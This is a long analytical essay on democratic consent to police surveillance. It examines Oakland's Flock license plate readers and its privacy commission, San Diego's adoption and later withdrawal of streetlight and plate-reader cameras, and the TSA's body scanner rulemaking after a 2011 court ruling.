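In July the police asked a council committee to accept the 2025 reports and decide whether the city should keep using each tool. Residents' comments on the item, City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports*, were strongly against Flock. Several residents objected to the longer list of search reasons. A self-described small business owner wrote that the list "keeps growing until it covers almost everything".

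### The evidence on crime

In 2025 the cameras assigned to the Oakland police read license plates 638.7 million times, or about 1.75 million times a day. The police delete reads after 30 days unless an investigation needs them, so the database holds around 52 million reads at any time, well over 100 per resident.

The police credited the cameras with helping them make 162 arrests, including 19 for murder or manslaughter, 22 for carjacking, 35 for robbery and 11 for human trafficking. They also recovered about 50 guns. In one case, robbers had switched plates, and officers identified the car from earlier camera sightings. The police had 509 officers in late 2025, while a study for the city recommended 877.

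The totals work out to one arrest for every 3.9 million reads, which shows how many innocent trips the police record for each arrest. The cameras may still be useful, since an extra read costs almost nothing. We also can't tell from these figures how many of the 162 people the police would have caught without the cameras.

The Bay Area Council, a business group that supports the cameras, credits them with part of Oakland's drop in crime. It cites police data showing that since 2023 homicides had fallen 47 percent, carjackings 66 percent and robberies 53 percent. The cameras may deserve some credit, but violent crime fell in most large American cities over the same years, and the comparison starts before Oakland's cameras were in use. The best outside evidence for fixed cameras is still the criminologists' study in City Journal, and the benefit it found was a fall in car theft.

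Oakland police make little use of the cameras against car theft. In 2025 the system generated about 620,000 alerts for stolen plates and 33,000 for stolen vehicles, nearly 1,800 a day in total. The police could not respond to so many and have switched off both kinds. They logged four arrests for motor vehicle theft. Residents who accepted the cameras as a way to find stolen cars therefore agreed to a use the police rarely make of them.

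The counts of recovered vehicles also don't match. The department's summary lists 174, but its breakdown by offense adds up to 25. The gap may consist largely of the more than 140 cars that officers seized, with warrants, for being used in sideshows, illegal street gatherings where drivers do stunts. If so, police seized most of the "recovered" vehicles from the people using them.

The council had weaker figures than these when it voted. A lieutenant told members in December 2025 that the cameras had led to 98 arrests, 32 recovered vehicles and 29 recovered guns since July 2024, Local News Matters reported. Those figures match the department's totals for the second half of 2024 alone. Either the council received numbers a year out of date, which understated the cameras' results, or the news report left out the end date.

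### The evidence on sharing and misuse

A 2015 state law bars California police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Oakland's police say they have blocked agencies outside California since they began using Flock. In comments on the July 2026 item, which the City of Oakland published, several residents claimed that the police had nevertheless shared data with federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

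Even if the police did block federal agencies, federal agents could have obtained data without an account. Nearly 70 California agencies could search Oakland's database in 2025, and an officer at any of them could run a plate for a federal colleague. To get access, an agency signed a form promising to search only when necessary, to record a reason, and not to use the data against people seeking abortions or gender-affirming care. The form did not mention immigration. The police reasoned that any search by an agency that had signed the form met the city's rules, so nobody had to check individual searches.

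In April 2026 the police drew up a stricter form that rules out immigration enforcement. When they reported to the commission, they were still sending the form to agencies that already had access.

Other agencies also decide part of what the cameras look for. Of the 1.1 million alerts in 2025, about 331,000 came from other agencies' lists. Oakland police told the commission that those agencies don't always tell them about their lists or what happened after an alert.

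Experience in nearby cities suggests that a police department can be honestly mistaken about who has access to its data. Mountain View ended its contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access its data without the local police knowing. Santa Cruz made a similar discovery in November 2025 and paused its part in Flock's statewide search, though its police chief said there was no evidence that federal agents had used the city's data. According to Berkeley's slides, Flock has since stopped its federal data-sharing pilots and tightened its default settings.

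Defenders of the contract said the feared harm had not happened. Tuan Ngo, a Vietnamese immigrant, told the council in December that nobody had been deported from Oakland because of a Flock camera, while the cameras had caught many violent robbers. No public record contradicts him on deportations, but a plate search that helped immigration officers find someone would be hard to trace afterward. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, among the supporters, so the dispute did not simply set the police against minority residents.

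The department said it knew of no misuse by its own officers. It had drawn a random sample of 500 searches and left out four that the software had generated. All of the remaining 496 named a type of crime, and 488 (98 percent) had a case or incident number. But since December 2024, Flock's software has required users to fill in both fields before searching, so the audit mostly tested whether the form worked. To look for misuse, an auditor would have to open the case files and check whether the plate was related to the case.

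The police published no audit of searches by outside agencies. Their new policy calls for one every year, but in the draft before the commission, the sentence on the audit's required size is cut off mid-word. The commission's July agenda, four weeks after it found that civil rights were safe, included allegations that two intelligence-sharing bodies had accessed Flock data in breach of the 2015 law. One of them, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, was on Oakland's 2024 list of approved agencies but not the 2025 list.

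### What other cities' laws have done

New York has a weaker kind of law. Under the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020, the police department must publish an impact and use policy 90 days before it starts using a new tool and take public comments. The department considers the comments and then goes ahead without a vote, so New Yorkers learn which tools exist but cannot refuse one. The procedure resembles federal notice and comment, except that no court makes the department reply to comments. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police criticized the published policies for using generic language and for covering several technologies in one document.

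In cities where elected officials do vote, some have refused or delayed contracts. Berkeley has an ordinance like Oakland's. In May 2026 its council adopted policies for drones and fixed cameras but held back a full contract with Flock and decided to invite other bids, even though Flock had accepted every change the city's lawyers proposed (Citizen Portal, *Berkeley adopts surveillance use policies, delays full Flock contract*, 2026). In September neighboring Albany's council rejected a replacement contract with Motorola that would have meant fewer cameras (Aleksey, *Flock is out*, 2026). Richmond's council postponed its decision and asked staff for data, while the police warned that they might have no working cameras by the end of the year (Umanzor, *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes*, 2026).

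It is doubtful that the ordinances explain much of this. American cities that have dropped plate-reader contracts outnumber those with a surveillance ordinance several times over, so most must have dropped them without one. An ordinance does not guarantee restraint, either. San Francisco has had one since 2019, but *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (Sturm, 2026) reports that existing rules much like the city's latest ones had failed to prevent questionable searches.

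The reviewing bodies also depend on police cooperation. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2025) complained to the council that the annual surveillance report had gone onto the agenda without the board's input or advance notice. In July 2026, the Los Angeles police commission, which has authority over the department, approved a suspension of Flock cameras until there was more oversight and public input. But the police had announced three days earlier that they had stopped working with the company, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026).

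Another weakness is that officials may not know a tool uses AI. In their study of Seattle's ordinance, *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft found cases where city employees had not recognized that a tool under review relied on machine learning. Reviewers who have not been told that a system makes guesses are unlikely to ask how often it is wrong, or about whom.

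### Do the laws legitimize what they were meant to check?

Vincent Southerland, a law professor at New York University, raises a deeper objection in *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (2023). Surveillance ordinances deal mostly with procedure, so they lead a city to spend more time discussing how the police should use a tool than whether the police should have that power at all. After a report, a hearing and a vote, officials can present the tool as the community's choice, which makes it harder to remove than if the police had bought it quietly.

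The minutes of 4 June give this argument some support. The commission considered six annual reports that evening and voted 5–0 on each that benefits outweighed costs and that civil rights were safe. The minutes record no discussion of four of them. Two reports covered equipment that the police had not used all year. The minutes also do not mention that the city was being sued over the plate-reader data when the commission made its finding on the readers. The police can now cite a favorable finding from an independent privacy body when someone objects to the cameras.

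Advocates of the ordinances reply that without them, police would likely acquire surveillance tools in secret. Before these laws, police departments often bought the tools with federal grants or through other agencies, and residents found out years later, if at all. An ordinance at least requires the council to approve the tools in public, and it lets residents sue if police bypass the council. Southerland partly agrees. He does not want cities to repeal the laws, and he urges people who oppose all police surveillance to use the disclosures and hearings to organize against it.

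Oakland's opponents of Flock have used the report that the ordinance requires the police to write. In July, several of them quoted its figure of 638 million plate reads to the council. The report also lists the agencies with access and shows that the stolen-car alerts are off. The reporter who discovered that the contract was unsigned credited the ordinance for most of what the public knows about the cameras.

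The Oakland evidence seems to support both sides. The same annual report contained a finding favorable to the police and the best material their critics have. Which side benefits more from such reports probably depends on whether a council ever withdraws a tool because of them. Oakland's council has not done so with plate readers.

### The commission and the five tests

The commission was not designed to be representative of the city. Politicians choose its members, who tend to be interested in privacy or technology, and a quorum of five can make a finding on behalf of everyone. The hearings drew far more people, but they were self-selected, and the balance of opinion seems to have changed between the November and December meetings. A deliberative poll could show what a cross-section of Oaklanders would think after hearing the evidence, which neither the commission nor the hearings can do.

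It is also hard to find out what the most heavily watched residents think. The ordinance requires the police to report the race of each person subject to a tool unless the commission waives the requirement. The police asked for a waiver because, they said, the cameras photograph plates and cannot determine race. But the police know whom they arrested and where the cameras are. They placed 60 cameras in one police area and 23 in another, based on a map of reported crime, and did not compare these numbers with who lives there.

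The commission can learn more about the cameras than any mini-public could, because its members review them year after year and see search totals, arrests and the names of agencies that have access. A panel that met for a few weekends would have had nothing like this information, most of which did not exist until the cameras had been running for a year. But nearly all of it comes from the police, who also decide what to count and audit.

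The police consulted the commission on live video and illegal dumping before either use was in place, but on the plate readers only after the state had hired Flock. Even if the city refused the cameras now, others would remain. Alameda County, which includes Oakland, voted 3–2 on 30 June 2026 to extend its own contract with the company, according to KTVU's *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension* (2026).

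The commission's advice had some influence. The council overruled it, but the privacy objections the commission raised in October reappeared in December as conditions on the contract. Elected members have a good claim to the last word. A weakness of the process is that the council did not have to answer the commission's reasons and could move the contract past a tied committee in five days.

Because the commission is permanent, the police could consult it when they wanted to use the data against illegal dumping. A town that held a single assembly in 2024 would have had no such body to consult. But yearly consultation protects residents only if the commission sometimes says no, and when commissioners resign, it loses their experience and their doubts.

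Oakland could give the commission's advice more weight without letting appointees overrule elected officials. Requiring six of the council's eight votes to overrule the commission would have changed nothing in December, when seven members voted to do so. It would probably have done more to require the council to publish a reply to each of the commission's objections before voting, as the Irish government must do when it rejects an assembly's recommendation. The council would then have had to explain in writing how it knew that federal agencies could not access the data.

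## San Diego's streetlight cameras

San Diego, a Californian city of about 1.4 million people, has shut down streetlight camera networks twice. The mayor ended the first in 2020, after residents learned that police were using video from streetlights the city had bought to save energy and count traffic. The city then passed a surveillance ordinance and set up a privacy board like Oakland's. In 2023 the council approved new cameras with license plate readers under those rules, and in November 2026 it withdrew that approval. Oakland's council has never withdrawn a plate-reader network, so San Diego offers better evidence of what it takes for a city to reverse such a decision.

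### A lighting program that included cameras

In 2016 Mayor Kevin Faulconer's office promoted the project as a way to save $2.8 million a year in energy costs, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Memo Reveals Huge Cost Overruns For San Diego's 'Smart Streetlights'*. The council agreed to borrow up to $30.2 million from General Electric to fit streetlights with efficient LED lamps. La Prensa San Diego's *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program* reported that the package also included about 3,200 units with cameras and microphones, which city staff called "sensor nodes". The city said the units would monitor traffic and pedestrians.

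The program was promoted for its energy savings, but most of its money went to sensors. According to *Proposed Response to Grand Jury Report* (2022), by the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst, which advises the city council, the city had drawn only $19.9 million of the loan and had spent $11.8 million of that, or 59 percent, on buying the sensors and initially running them. Energy savings came to $475,000 a year, about a sixth of what the mayor's office had promised, partly because the city bought 9,000 lamps instead of the planned 14,000.

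The sensors also failed at their stated purpose. The city installed 3,051 of them, but only 2,005 were fully working in June 2020. The department meant to use the traffic data decided the system couldn't produce the kind it needed for planning. By 2022, restoring the sensors' software would have helped only the police.

### How the police came to use the video

The police took well over a year to realize that the streetlights had cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune history reposted by PANA, a group that works with immigrants and refugees. In 2018 they began retrieving footage to investigate violent crimes, including a fatal shooting at a fast-food restaurant. Nobody watched the cameras live. One camera recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man outside a jail, and prosecutors later used the footage to convict the deputy.

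City staff do not seem to have hidden a police use for the cameras from the council in 2016, because the police didn't have one yet. The council could have asked how else the cameras might be used, but it didn't have to, and the police weren't required to go back to the council two years later. Informed consent therefore requires more than an honest account of how a buyer intends to use a tool.

By January 2020 the dispute had reached a council committee. The committee unanimously rejected city staff's proposed policy for using the streetlight data and asked for a surveillance ordinance instead, according to the recitals in San Diego City Council's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 5 of the San Diego Municipal Code*. Privacy advocates, civil rights groups and technology experts had formed the TRUST SD Coalition, which wanted to know who could see the footage and whether the police were watching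 people.

In September 2020 Faulconer ordered the sensors turned off. In practice the city stopped paying the running costs, an estimated $2.4 million a year, and lost remote access to the video. Staff could still retrieve footage by going to a streetlight within five days of the recording, which suggests some cameras kept recording. The city went on repaying about $1 million a year for the sensors. It also had 1,000 more sensors in storage, which it had bought with $2.9 million from a federal community development program, and it expected to have to return that money.

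### The ordinance and its first test

The council first backed two ordinances in November 2020, one to govern surveillance technology and one to create a Privacy Advisory Board. Both became law in 2022. The main one, known as the TRUST Ordinance, broadly follows Oakland's model. Wray (2022) reports in *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* that city staff must also hold community meetings in the areas where they want to use a tool before they submit its impact report and use policy.

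Unlike in Oakland, the mayor appoints all nine board members, and the council confirms them. The law reserves some seats for experts, including a privacy or civil rights lawyer, an auditor and a computer security specialist.

A grand jury, a panel of citizens that reviews local government in California, tried to get around the new process almost at once. In June 2022 it urged the city to give the cameras back to police without waiting for the board, citing a "dramatic rise in crime". The reply drafted for the mayor and council refused on the grounds that there was no emergency. It put crime at about 22 offenses per 1,000 residents, compared with about 95 at the 1989 peak. It also rejected the grand jury's finding that the cameras raised no valid privacy issues, because the board had not yet reviewed the cameras.

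A year later Mayor Todd Gloria, Faulconer's successor, was campaigning for new cameras. In Gloria (2023), *Smart Streetlight Program to Enhance Public Safety Moves Forward*, he cited the grand jury's finding on privacy as a reason to support them, but did not mention that the reply drafted in his name had disagreed with that finding.

The police asked for 500 cameras with plate readers, this time stating openly that they were for solving crimes. The board advised against the plan. The council approved the use policies on 1 August 2023 and a five-year agreement on 14 November. Ubicquia supplied the cameras, with Flock Safety as its subcontractor for the plate readers. This was the first technology the city authorized under the ordinance, and the process took nearly eight months, according to the City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance*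 (2023).

The second network therefore began with far better consent than the first. The public knew its purpose and could comment before the city signed, and elected members voted on the tool's use as well as its price. The process was weakest where the council overruled the only body whose job was to examine the privacy risks.

### How the law shrank

The ordinance covered every surveillance technology the city already had, more than 300 in all. If each review took eight months and the city did them one at a time, they would take 200 years. Departments originally had a year to get them all approved. In July 2023, when none had finished the process, the council unanimously extended the deadline to 2026 (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*).

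The council majority blamed the delay on the law's definition of surveillance, which it argued was too broad because it covered key cards that only city employees used. Supporters of the law replied that the city had never produced a full list of its technologies and had long left a board seat empty, Government Technology reported. Both complaints seem fair. By July 2024 the board needed new members to keep meeting, and the council appointed three and reappointed two.

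In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to amend the law. Courthouse News lists exemptions for security cameras at public facilities, for a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also use, and for city staff on federal task forces. In 2022 Councilmember Raul Campillo had proposed a task-force exemption for police, which passed an early vote 5–4 and drew public anger.

Exempting key cards is reasonable, but exempting databases is harder to justify, because a city can change how its cameras are used by connecting their records to other records, without altering the cameras. The amendments therefore exempted some of the changes most likely to make people object to a tool they had accepted.

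### The case for keeping the cameras

San Diego's police and mayor argued that plate readers help an understaffed department identify suspects quickly, particularly in killings. The mayor's office added that alerts reduce unnecessary stops by directing officers to cars linked to a crime. The system deleted records after 30 days unless an investigation needed them. In October 2026, Mayor Gloria was still arguing that limiting the readers would amount to "making life easier for criminals".

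Part of this case is well supported. Even the reply that rebuffed the grand jury accepted that the original streetlights had helped police solve violent crimes, and the deputy's conviction shows that cameras can also catch officers. As in Oakland, though, individual successes don't show how much the cameras added.

In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), a memorandum dated 5 November, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board told the city council that Flock and the police department were not complying with the ordinance. It advised the city to stop using the license plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report.

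The council had already made continued use of the plate readers conditional on approval of that report. On 9 December it heard hundreds of speakers, most of them against the readers, in a meeting of nearly six hours. It then voted 5–3 to renew the plate readers and 6–2 to renew the streetlight cameras. It also unanimously approved 52 other police technologies that night, but most of the argument concerned the plate readers and cameras.

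The contract also made refusal harder, because the readers came as a package with the cameras and switching off only the readers would not have saved money, according to OB Rag's *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (2025). Councilmember Henry Foster III objected that the police captain who had handled the contract had since retired and gone to work for Flock.

### Why the majority changed in 2026

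Within a day of the renewal, council leaders LaCava and Lee (2025) asked the police to look for other plate-reader vendors. Their memo, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, cited "a significant shift at the federal level" since the city signed its contract in September 2023, which had made residents worry about the safety of surveillance data. That worry did not depend on any change to the cameras or the city's rules.

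The worry had a basis, because outside agencies had already accessed the network's plate data without authorization. Tamrat, a reporter for the San Diego newspaper Voice & Viewpoint, counts nearly 13,000 such accesses between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024, or about 650 a day. The mayor blamed a configuration error. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks public controversies, lists Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the agencies. The police found the access and closed it, and they say they do not share the data.

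In June 2026 a majority of the council still voted to continue the contract. In September the local branch of the ACLU sued the city and its police over the cameras. On 13 October Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, called for their removal. He argued that they caused too much fear in local communities, where families feared the cameras were helping the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. He did not point to a new breach by San Diego's police. His change of position gave opponents five of the nine votes, and a week later a council committee voted unanimously to advance cancellation.

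Five votes would not have been enough to override a veto from the mayor. *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026), published on 12 November, led to the sixth. In 2025 the department's internal affairs unit was investigating an officer who had answered a domestic violence call and later begun a sexual relationship with the woman involved. Investigators searched the plate database for his car and hers to see whether they had been near each other. La Prensa San Diego's *Campillo Withdraws Support for SDPD Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that the search found nothing. The officer admitted the relationship and no longer works for the department.

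The department defended the search. A spokesperson said internal affairs had used the readers in six investigations, each into a specific allegation, and that the use policy was not limited to crime. Many residents might have approved the search if asked, since investigating an officer for exploiting a victim is a serious purpose, but it meant looking up where a woman's car had been after she called the police for help. According to the Dispute Index summary, the police union objected too, demanding that the city stop using Flock data in non-criminal investigations of officers. It later told its members that the city had agreed. Residents had been asking for similar limits on surveillance of themselves.

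Campillo withdrew his support the same day. He said his backing had "never been unconditional" and called for a suspension and an audit. Councilmember Marni von Wilpert also stopped supporting the program. On 13 November the mayor promised not to use his veto, saying that Flock and the city's use of the readers had "clearly lost public trust". Council President Joe LaCava brought the annual review forward from December.

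Members may also have had political reasons. La Prensa describes Campillo as a front-runner to succeed Gloria in 2028, and opposition to Flock was growing nationally, so the votes were probably not a response to evidence alone. But changing position because voters object is also part of how an elected council is supposed to work.

### What the council withdrew

On 16 November, after hours of almost unanimous opposition from speakers, the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end authorization for the plate readers. According to Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*, the nearly $12 million contract could not be split, so Foster moved to withdraw authorization for the streetlight cameras as well. That motion passed 5–2, with Campillo and Vivian Moreno against. The package had protected the plate readers a year earlier, but now it left the council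 no simple way to keep the video and drop the plate database.

By noon the next day, every officer had lost access to the system except two administrators who were shutting it down. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had disconnected its services. The city kept data that police had already saved as evidence and asked Flock to erase the rest. Ubicquia is to take the cameras down at no charge. *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026) gives the deadline as 1 February. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a fixed network of plate readers. At the same meeting, the council renewed dozens of other police technologies.

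### Which changes brought the question back

San Diego's cameras changed in several ways over eight years, and only some of the changes led anybody to ask the public again.

| Change | When | Did the public get a say first? |
|---|---|---|
| Police start using traffic cameras to investigate crime | 2018 | No, and no law required it |
| Police request 500 cameras with plate readers | 2023 | Yes, through the board and two council votes |
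| Outside agencies gain access to plate data | December 2023 | No, and police closed the access weeks later |
| Internal affairs searches plates in misconduct cases | 2025 | No, because police read the policy as allowing it |
| Federal immigration enforcement intensifies | 2025 | No, but the annual review let the council respond |
| Police sign up for Nova, another Flock product | By April 2026 | No, the deal came out in the press |

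Only the request for new equipment went through a review before it took effect. A purchase is easy to recognize because it has a price and a signature. The other changes were in who used the data, why they used it, or what the data might lead to, and none of them required new equipment on the streetlights.

Nova is software that lets police search their own records alongside other data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) disclosed in April that San Diego's police had quietly signed a deal for it, four months after LaCava and Lee asked them to consider Flock's competitors. If the department had classed Nova as a new surveillance technology, the law would have required council approval before police used it. But city departments make that first judgment themselves, as Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) explains, and the 2024 amendments had already exempted some databases from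 the law.

The internal affairs searches raised the same problem. The department held that misconduct cases fell within the approved uses, so it saw no change to ask the public about. Critics thought the searches plainly broke the policy. The police usually decided whether a use was new, and therefore whether the public heard about it.

An annual review partly makes up for this, because it takes place whether or not anyone admits to a change. It was the only procedure in San Diego that could respond to a change outside the city, such as a new federal policy. But the yearly vote depends on the quality of the report behind it. Internal affairs searched the woman's plate in August 2025, four months before the council renewed the readers, and Campillo's statement implies that he learned of it only in November 2026. The members who voted for renewal evidently did not know about the search, which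 later changed some of their minds.

### Was the reversal a failure of consent?

Supporters of the cameras can fairly call the outcome a failure. The city spent years on hearings, adopted what Gloria called some of the strongest safeguards in the country, and ended up with no streetlight cameras. Detectives can't plan around a tool that the city might remove after one news story. Other police departments may conclude that it is safer not to ask the public. If approval can be lost over six searches of the kind described, it is hard to see what level of care would have preserved it.

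The reversal is better described as the consent process working late, since consent includes the right to withdraw. San Diego's council was scheduled to reconsider, and when it did, the police lost access within a day, the mayor accepted the result, and nobody had to win a lawsuit. In 2020, by contrast, residents had depended on one mayor's order and an unpaid bill.

The city missed a chance to repair the arrangement in 2025, when the council renewed it despite the board's report that the police were out of compliance. If the council had accepted the board's advice to pause until the police fixed their report, the city might have found the internal affairs searches, written a narrow rule for them and kept the license plate readers. Campillo had asked for a suspension and an audit, which was less drastic than what happened. By November 2026, council members who might once have accepted tighter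 rules no longer trusted the police to follow them.

Federal immigration enforcement is a harder case because no local safeguard fully addresses it. A city can forbid its police to share data and still face a subpoena, a misconfigured account or a new state law. Whitburn would probably have objected even if an audit had found no problems. The 2023 approval rested on an assumption about how the federal government would behave. When that assumption proved wrong, it was reasonable to ask for approval again, even though the police had done nothing to cause the change.

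San Diego's experience suggests that a city should reopen the question when police want to use the data for a new kind of purpose, when a new group of people can search it, and when new software links it to other records. The city should also do so after a serious breach, or after a major change in the law or in the conduct of an agency that might obtain the data. The annual vote then covers whatever these rules miss. Someone outside the police department has to decide whether a change qualifies, and the privacy board could do that if the law let it call for a review on its own.

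More triggers would mean more work for San Diego's board, which was overwhelmed by its first 300 technologies. The city could handle the extra work only if it stopped holding hearings on key cards and search engines and used the time to review tools that record the public. It could also align its contracts with its reviews. San Diego signed a five-year agreement for a tool whose permission it reviewed every year, and bundled two technologies that its council turned out to view differently. Separate contracts that the city could end at each review would have let members reject the plate database without also deciding about the cameras.

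## Airport body scanners and a comment period held after deployment

San Diego's council could switch off its plate readers because a city law required the police to seek permission again every year. Federal agencies do not need a vote for each tool they use, and the public's main formal chance to respond is the notice-and-comment procedure. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began using body scanners as a main check in 2009. It asked for comments on them in 2013, after a court ordered it to.

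### From trials to routine use

Metal detectors can't find plastic explosives. In 2004 Congress told TSA to give high priority to developing and deploying equipment that could find nonmetallic weapons and explosives. The agency bought two kinds of body scanner. One used millimeter waves, a form of radio energy, and the other, called backscatter, used low-intensity X-rays. Both produced a crude picture of the passenger without clothes.

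TSA began testing body scanners in 2005, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington. From 2007 it scanned some passengers it had selected for extra checks. In February 2009 it had only 40 machines, but that year it tried them at six airports as the first check for everyone. Then, on 25 December 2009, a man tried to blow up an airliner over the United States with a nonmetallic explosive hidden in his underwear. TSA's scanners could not have caught him because his flight had started abroad, but the attack showed that metal detectors miss such explosives. Early in 2010 the agency decided to use scanners as the first check everywhere, and by the end of that year it had 486 scanners at 78 airports.

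TSA took privacy precautions. A filter blurred each passenger's face, and the officer who viewed the image sat in a separate room where phones were not allowed. The system deleted the image once the passenger was cleared. Passengers could choose a pat-down instead, although many did not know this. TSA told campaigners that the machines could not store or transmit images. EPIC later obtained documents showing that the agency had required its suppliers to build in both abilities, and the chairman of a House committee asked TSA to explain the contradiction.

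EPIC and more than 30 other groups wrote to the government in May 2009, asking it to suspend the use of body scanners for primary screening and hold a 90-day public rulemaking. TSA's reply dealt with privacy and ignored the request for a rulemaking. The groups sent a formal petition in April 2010. TSA answered that it did not have to take comments each time it improved its screening, and EPIC sued in July.

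### The 2011 ruling

In July 2011, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (Ginsburg, 2011) that TSA should have asked for comments. The court rejected EPIC's other claims and allowed TSA to keep using the scanners.

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts several kinds of rules from notice and comment, including rules about an agency's own procedures, rules that only interpret existing law, and general statements of policy. TSA argued that its scanner policy fit all three exemptions, none of which concerns security.

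TSA called the policy procedural because passengers had always had to pass a checkpoint and had never been allowed to carry weapons. Ginsburg thought this description too abstract, because a machine that produces an image of the unclothed body invades privacy in a way a metal detector does not, and few if any regulatory procedures affect so many people so directly. He considered the difference between procedure and substance one of degree, and thought this effect serious enough that the public should have had a chance to comment.

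Second, the agency argued that it had only interpreted its duty to look for weapons and its regulation requiring passengers to comply with screening. Ginsburg saw some merit in this but reasoned that, if it were enough, an agency could issue one broad regulation, such as a duty to clear the checkpoint, and then impose any specific demand without consulting the public. Congress had told TSA to develop and test new equipment but had not specifically told it to make scanners the first check.

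Finally, a statement of policy does not bind anyone. TSA pointed out that some airports had no scanners and that it could stop using them at any time. Ginsburg replied that passengers have to comply with whatever procedure is in force on the day they fly, and called it "absurd" to suggest that they are not bound by the choices they face at the checkpoint.

The exemption closest to a security exception is "good cause", which applies when taking comments would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. TSA asked the judges to confirm that it could still use this exemption, but they declined to express a view. The case therefore does not settle whether an agency facing an urgent threat may skip the comment period.

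The reasoning may not apply to many other surveillance tools, because it relied on the facts that scanners intrude on the body and that passengers must submit to the checkpoint. A federal agency that searches a commercial database of license plates requires nothing of drivers, who often don't know about the search, and the agency could argue that it has made no rule.

EPIC's constitutional claim failed for different reasons. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts treat airport screening as an "administrative search", meant mainly to protect the public, not to find evidence of crime. Such a search requires no suspicion of the individual, and judges weigh its intrusion on privacy against the government's need for it. The scanners could find liquid and powder explosives, and TSA blurred and deleted the images. Ginsburg found it "more telling" that any passenger could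 choose a pat-down instead. EPIC argued that the scanners were more invasive than necessary, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to require the least intrusive search available.

Protecting passengers and catching criminals are less separate than this suggests. In an earlier case that Ginsburg discussed, another appeals court upheld a checkpoint search that ended with an officer taking crack cocaine from a passenger's pocket. A search allowed without suspicion because of the threat of bombs can therefore produce evidence of drug crimes, which is a form of function creep. When TSA finally took comments, one person complained about this "mission creep".

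### A remedy without a deadline

A court that finds a rule was improperly adopted can cancel ("vacate") it, or send it back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency fixes the mistake. Judges usually weigh how serious the mistake is against how much disruption cancellation would cause. The D.C. Circuit let TSA keep using the scanners because removing them would "severely disrupt an essential security operation" and because it found the policy lawful apart from the missing procedure. It told TSA to act promptly but set no deadline.

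The remedy gave TSA little reason to hurry, since the agency kept its scanners whether or not it asked for comments. Still, it is hard to fault the judges for not sending airports back to metal detectors 19 months after the underwear bomb. EPIC twice asked the court to enforce the order, and the judges refused in November 2011 and February 2012, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. They refused a third time in September 2012, but only after the government had said that its proposal would be ready by the end of February. The judges said they expected it to be published before the end of March 2013, and TSA published it on 26 March.

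The comment period closed on 24 June 2013, but TSA had still not issued a final rule in July 2015, when the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked the court to compel one within 90 days. The National Center for Transgender Equality and the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, joined the request. In October the court ordered the government to produce a schedule. The government's filing gave 3 March 2016 as the publication date (Competitive Enterprise Institute, *Government Submits TSA Body Scanner Final Rule Schedule to Court*, 2015), and TSA met it. TSA took more than four and a half years to carry out an order to act promptly, and sped up only after it had a deadline.

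By then TSA counted about 793 scanners at nearly 157 airports. It put the cost of the program from 2008 to 2017 at $2.15 billion. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016), a review by Congress's audit office, shows that $1.44 billion of this came before 2015, so TSA had spent two-thirds of the money before it answered the public's comments.

TSA denies that it left the public uninformed. *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), its final rule, cites a privacy assessment the agency published in January 2008, brochures at the pilot airports and a report to Congress. The D.C. Circuit refused to make the government pay EPIC's legal fees because it found TSA's reading of the law wrong but reasonable. Still, a passenger who picked up a brochure in 2008 learned about the scanners but got no reply to any objection.

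### What commenters said and how TSA answered

The docket received more than 5,500 comments, according to *Final Brief for Respondents* (Mizer, Phillips and colleagues, 2016), the government's later defense of the rule. TSA did not publish a count of comments for and against the scanners, but wrote that "many" opposed them and "a number" supported them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Final Reply Brief* (2016) said the vast majority were opposed. The think tank was suing TSA at the time, but the agency's own summary also suggests that opponents outnumbered supporters, since it lists far more objections than endorsements.

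Privacy was the most common complaint. TSA responded mainly with new software, automatic target recognition, which shows the same generic outline for every passenger and draws a box where it detects something. This met the objection to nude images, but an officer usually still pats down the area in the box. Transgender travelers had told TSA that they feared being outed and humiliated, and the software solved only part of the problem for them. The agency offered better training for officers and a private room on request.

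Many commenters wanted TSA to return to metal detectors and swab randomly chosen passengers for traces of explosives, which the agency had listed as "Alternative 3". TSA replied that swabs take too long and detect only explosives, so they would miss a ceramic knife. These reasons are incomplete. Rotenberg, Butler and Scott (2016) argued for EPIC in *Brief for Petitioner* that the agency had calculated costs and benefits in depth only for scanners and for patting down every passenger, an option hardly anybody wanted.

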